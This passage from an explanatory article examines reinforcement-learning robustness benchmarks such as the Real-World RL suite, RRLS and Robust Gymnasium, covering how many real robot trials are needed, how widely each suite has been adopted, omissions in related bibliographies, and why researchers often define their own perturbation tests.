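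Real trials are expensive, and convincing results take many of them. NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021), which covers driving and terrain rather than pushes, requires at least ten repetitions without a fault to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. With one fault, it requires 20. Estimating a success rate precisely takes even more trials. By a standard formula that makes few assumptions, 30 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 25 percentage points on either side of the measured rate.

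Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed even when its predictions are unreliable. The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) starts with a set of simulators and every possible value of the robot's true mean score. Before each real trial, it uses the simulators' predictions to bet against each value, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted well so far. It rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied their stake by 20. The values that remain form an interval, which is wider when the simulators are poor. Bets against the true value can't win on average, so the chance of ever ruling it out is at most 5%, however poor the simulators are.

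With up to 30 trials, the intervals were about a third narrower than those from other methods with valid guarantees. The experiments included results from a four-legged Unitree Go2 hit by a pendulum under ASTM's draft procedure. Chen and Weng had no matching simulator for that robot, so they used artificial score distributions. For a G1 humanoid following speed commands, they used three MuJoCo versions of the robot with different physical parameters, such as joint damping. A perturbation suite could supply many more such versions, and the real trials would determine how much weight to give each one.

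## Have the suites been adopted or ignored?

No suite has become the standard test for new robust algorithms, and results are comparable only if different groups run the same test. Researchers have used the Real-World RL suite in most years since 2020, but many of them kept its robots and safety constraints and chose their own perturbations. Researchers have also cited the newer suites and borrowed parts of them, but there is little sign that groups other than the developers publish scores on their tests.

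### Code that stopped changing in 2020

Google Research created the code repository for the Real-World RL suite on March 23, 2020, and last changed it on August 11 of that year. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold announced the suite on Google's research blog the next day. By the end of March 2025, the repository had 352 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub) and 29 forks (copies users make to change the code). SourcePulse's *realworldrl_suite* page lists a later count of 364 stars and also dates the last change to five years ago. It shows no bug reports or proposed changes in the most recent month.

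Unchanging code is not necessarily a fault in a benchmark, because old and new scores would no longer be comparable if the tasks changed. But the software around the suite has changed, making it harder to get started than it was in 2020. The repository's PPO example requires TensorFlow 1.15, a version from 2019. The examples also look for a MuJoCo license key by default, although MuJoCo has been free since 2021. Neither obstacle should stop a determined user, and the DMPO example doesn't depend on one version of TensorFlow.

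Google Research called the software a "challenge framework", but its guide doesn't mention a competition or a leaderboard. The guide links to a paper for the best scores so far. Once somebody beats those scores, newcomers have to search the literature to find the current best.

### Citations and actual use

Citations are a poor measure of how many people run the suite, and papers that ran its tasks are better evidence. The suite's 2020 paper was republished in a journal in 2021 as *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning: definitions, benchmarks and analysis*. The first part of that title is also the title of the 2019 position paper, which came with no benchmark software. A search for those words therefore mixes citations of the software with citations of the list of nine challenges. Adding up citations of the two versions of the suite's paper counts some papers twice, such as *Optimal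 Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), which cites both.

The suite's first users were close colleagues of its designers. In June 2020, Google DeepMind (2020) announced RL Unplugged, a collection of recorded data for offline learning that included tasks from the suite alongside Atari games and the ordinary Control Suite. DeepMind chose the suite's tasks on the grounds that they were still hard for strong online algorithms. Four of the seven people who wrote the suite's paper (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz, Li and Paduraru) also worked on RL Unplugged.

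Later in 2020, *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, which Mankowitz also co-wrote, ran all its experiments on the suite. Its six tasks each combined a robot and a movement with a safety constraint and a perturbation. STAC and Sampled MuZero, the two later algorithms with scores on the complete severity levels, also came from DeepMind.

Outside the company, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) used the Easy, Medium and Hard levels for the walker and the quadruped. It kept the original action and reward delays, action repetition and action noise, but had no sensor noise because its controllers used camera images instead of sensor readings. The controllers had also trained in the unperturbed simulator first, whereas the 2020 agents learned under the perturbations from the start. Scores from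 the two experiments are therefore not comparable, although the levels have the same names.

Since then, several of the suite's users have come from safe reinforcement learning. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RAMU and used one of the suite's safety constraints for each task. Every constraint has an adjustable coefficient, and a smaller coefficient leaves less room for safe behavior. For each task, they chose among four values from 0.15 to 0.30 by comparing the performance of CRPO, an existing safe algorithm, with that of MPO, which ignores the constraint. They wanted a constraint that was hard to satisfy but still allowed good performance. They then tested robustness by varying one physical parameter of the simulator.

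In 2025, As and colleagues used the suite and counted it among the "well established" benchmarks for continuous control. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) used three of its tasks with their standard constraints, which limit the humanoid's joint positions, the walker's joint speeds and the position of the cart under the pole. The paper follows Queeney and Benosman's approach to perturbations but uses its own ranges instead of the suite's severity levels. Queeney and Benosman altered the simulator to test finished policies, while the 2026 paper varies it during training to imitate the gap between a simulator and the real system.

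The suite is still in use six years after its release, though researchers have kept using its safety constraints more than its severity levels. Those who load its robots and then set their own perturbations save some programming, but they can't compare their scores with anyone else's, which the severity levels were meant to make possible.

### Missing from two bibliographies

Zouitine and colleagues wrote in 2024 that robust reinforcement learning "lacks standardized benchmarks". They survey more than a dozen earlier benchmarks, from Atari games to robot arms and safety tests, but not the Real-World RL suite, which they don't cite. They do cite RL Unplugged, which contains tasks from the suite.

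Gu and colleagues made the same complaint a year later and called the lack of a standard "a key bottleneck to progress". As far as they knew, RRLS was the only existing benchmark designed specifically for robustness. Their long bibliography also omits the 2020 suite.

Neither Zouitine and colleagues' paper nor Gu and colleagues' Robust Gymnasium mentions the named severity levels that Google published in its 2020 suite. Zouitine and colleagues had some grounds for the omission, because they studied the worst case for a controller that does no further training, and the suite's published levels measure neither worst cases nor finished controllers. The omission is harder to defend in Robust Gymnasium, which counts in-training tests as tests of robustness and perturbs observations, actions and physics, as the 2020 suite already did. The phrase "designed specifically" is a partial defence, since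 the older suite also covers safety constraints and offline learning.

Neither paper gives a reason for leaving the suite out. The simplest explanation is that people who work on robustness had not come across it. A search for "robust" in titles and keywords would miss it, because its name refers to the real world and the journal version has the keywords "Reinforcement learning", "Real-world" and "Applied reinforcement learning".

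In RobustRLlib, which shares two authors with Robust Gymnasium, Chen and colleagues cite the 2020 suite for sensor noise and delays and include it in their comparison of benchmarks. They seem undecided about how to classify it. Their introduction lists it with RRLS and Robust Gymnasium as an existing benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, but their survey of related work puts it among benchmarks for "related settings".

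Chen and colleagues also report that researchers still typically test robust methods in different environments and under different shifts. Gu and colleagues said much the same before Robust Gymnasium was available. If Chen and colleagues are right, three suites in six years had not given the field a common test. Two members of Chen's team had built one of those suites. The team also had a reason to stress the gap, because it was introducing a new benchmark, so its claim needs independent support.

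In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) cite the Real-World RL suite, RRLS and safe-control-gym, but object that such suites only simulate some of the challenges of real tasks inside virtual environments. Their own six environments include releasing water from a dam, running an elevator, trading currencies and managing a battery in a small power grid. The battery task uses real-world datasets and penalizes the controller for wearing out the battery.

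This approach avoids part of the problem of choosing perturbation ranges, because real data determine much of how conditions vary. But recorded data contain only conditions that have already occurred, and an engineer may want to test a controller in a drought worse than any on record. Users could build such a test in *Gym4ReaL*, which lets them change the dynamics of its environments, but they would have to decide how severe to make the drought.

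### Uptake of the newer suites

SuReLI's *Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite* (RRLS) repository had 20 stars and no forks when last indexed. SuReLI had added code twice in the preceding year and had not published a numbered release. In the installation guide, SuReLI asks users to install both Gymnasium and RRLS from source and promises a simpler command after the release of Gymnasium 1.0, which came out in October 2024.

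The clearest use of the RRLS ranges is in the IWOCS experiments, but all three IWOCS authors also worked on RRLS. The experiments are also weak evidence that the software has spread, because the ranges come from Tanabe and colleagues and a researcher can copy them without installing RRLS.

Robust Gymnasium has had more influence on how other researchers design tests. OmniPiano, *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* and RobustRLlib all borrow parts of it, but RobustRLlib shares authors with Robust Gymnasium, so it doesn't count as independent adoption. None of the three repeats a test that Gu and colleagues ran, and doing so would be difficult without published tables of scores.

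*RoboRAN* (2025), a framework for training robots to navigate, cites both RRLS and Robust Gymnasium. Salaorni and colleagues include safe-control-gym in their survey, and Chen and colleagues compare their library with ODRL and RoAd-RL. These mentions show that benchmark designers know one another's work, but not that anyone has run the tests.

It is too early to judge whether the suites from 2026 have been adopted. RobustRLlib appeared only in late October, so other groups have had hardly any time to train controllers and publish the results. Its ready-made robust algorithms may help it spread, because researchers need older methods to compare new ones with.

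### Five recent papers

A small sample of papers from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of what researchers do when they don't use a suite. The sample excludes papers that introduce a suite, as well as *SPiDR* and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, because those two turn up in a search for the Real-World RL suite's name and would bias the count.

The remaining two papers in the sample are *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025).

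| Paper | Task | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four walking or running robots and a reaching arm | Shifted rewards, or a moved target |
| Wang and Liu | Overcooked, a cooking game | Extra objects in the kitchen |
| *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* | Control tasks for planning controllers | Changed gravity, a steady force and kicks |
| *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* | A walking humanoid | Unfamiliar motor behavior, soft ground and altered feet |
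| Khor and Weng | A humanoid stepping and walking | Forces chosen by a trained attacker |

None of the five papers used a test from a suite. Four used their own perturbations, although *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* took its categories from Robust Gymnasium. The fifth, by Liu and colleagues, followed the procedures of two earlier papers.

Five papers are too few to establish how often researchers use the suites. None of the five used one, but even if they were a random sample of the literature, that result would be compatible with suites being used in up to about 45% of papers, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample is not random, and one of the papers is about a game. The sample does show that researchers can still publish work on robustness without using a suite, and it gives some clues about why they do so.

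### Why researchers pass the suites over

The best-supported explanation is that researchers mean different things by robustness, and the suites don't cover all of them. Liu and colleagues want controllers that cope with a badly specified reward. They train four robots under random shifts that can reward moving backward, then score them by the original reward. For the reaching arm, they train normally and move the target during the test. RRLS doesn't perturb rewards. Robust Gymnasium can add noise to them, but noise around the correct reward is a different problem from a reward that encourages the wrong direction.

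Wang and Liu study what happens when someone rearranges the scene before an agent starts. Making the agent's torso heavier or adding sensor noise would not test this. They chose Overcooked because, in their view, mainstream benchmarks such as MuJoCo may not explicitly include this kind of interaction between an agent and its surroundings. One change they use is putting an onion on an empty counter, and they measure severity by the number of such changes.

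Differences in definition don't explain every decision not to use a suite. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* tests changes in gravity and outside forces, which existing suites can produce. It uses Robust Gymnasium's categories but still defines its own disturbances.

Old software may have discouraged use of the Real-World RL suite, and the dates in its repository support this explanation, but researchers still used the suite in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026. RRLS is four years younger, so age can't explain why few researchers use it. Its manual installation may matter more, though no paper in the sample mentions trying to install it.

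Researchers may also have moved to simulators that run on graphics processors. Within a year of its creation, Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo Playground*, a library for training robots in such simulators, had 1,339 stars, 182 forks and nearly 5,000 downloads a month. Seventy-two people had reported problems or asked questions, and 21 had proposed code changes. Playground includes classic tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, so researchers can run tasks much like those in the Real-World RL suite without the old wrappers.

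Speed matters for robustness tests because they multiply the number of episodes, as the RRLS mesh does. Chen and colleagues used Isaac Lab for their humanoid and drawer tests. It can also randomize its robots' physics, which already covers much of what a domain randomization wrapper does.

The popularity of these simulators is only indirect evidence that speed affected adoption of the suites. People download Playground for all kinds of robot learning, and robustness testing is a small part of that, so its star count would be far higher than any specialist suite's. Playground also dates from 2025, too late to explain why the 2020 severity levels attracted so few users in their first four years. None of the papers discussed here gives slowness as a reason for rejecting a suite.

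The lack of a fixed default test helps explain why Robust Gymnasium has not produced a shared table of scores. A default may be necessary for comparable scores, but two other suites show that publishing one is not enough. The Real-World RL suite has had its three levels since 2020, and RRLS comes with a default set of test environments for each of its mass and friction ranges, yet neither default has caught on.

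Habit probably also plays a part. A new method has to beat the methods closest to it, and the easiest way to compare them is to repeat the test from the earlier paper. Liu and colleagues reused two earlier procedures in this way, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reused the setup of Queeney and Benosman. This practice does produce standards of a kind, but each is used only within a small group of related papers.

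Researchers may avoid the suites because a test of their own lets them choose perturbation ranges that suit their method. They clearly have the opportunity, but that doesn't show that this is their motive. Queeney and Benosman set their own safety coefficients, but they based them on the performance of two existing algorithms and gave a sensible reason. Readers can't tell from the range alone whether it was chosen for convenience or to favor a method.

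Researchers could separate the two by running each of a set of published methods twice with the same code, once on the perturbations its inventors used and once on a suite's default test. If the methods consistently beat their base algorithms by more on the inventors' tests, favorable choices would be a likely cause, although some of the difference could come from methods designed for one kind of perturbation. RobustRLlib provides half of this experiment. The offline methods gained little over their base algorithms on its common grid, but Chen and colleagues did not rerun the original tests, and at least two of those methods (ATLA and RSC) are offline adaptations of online learning algorithms.
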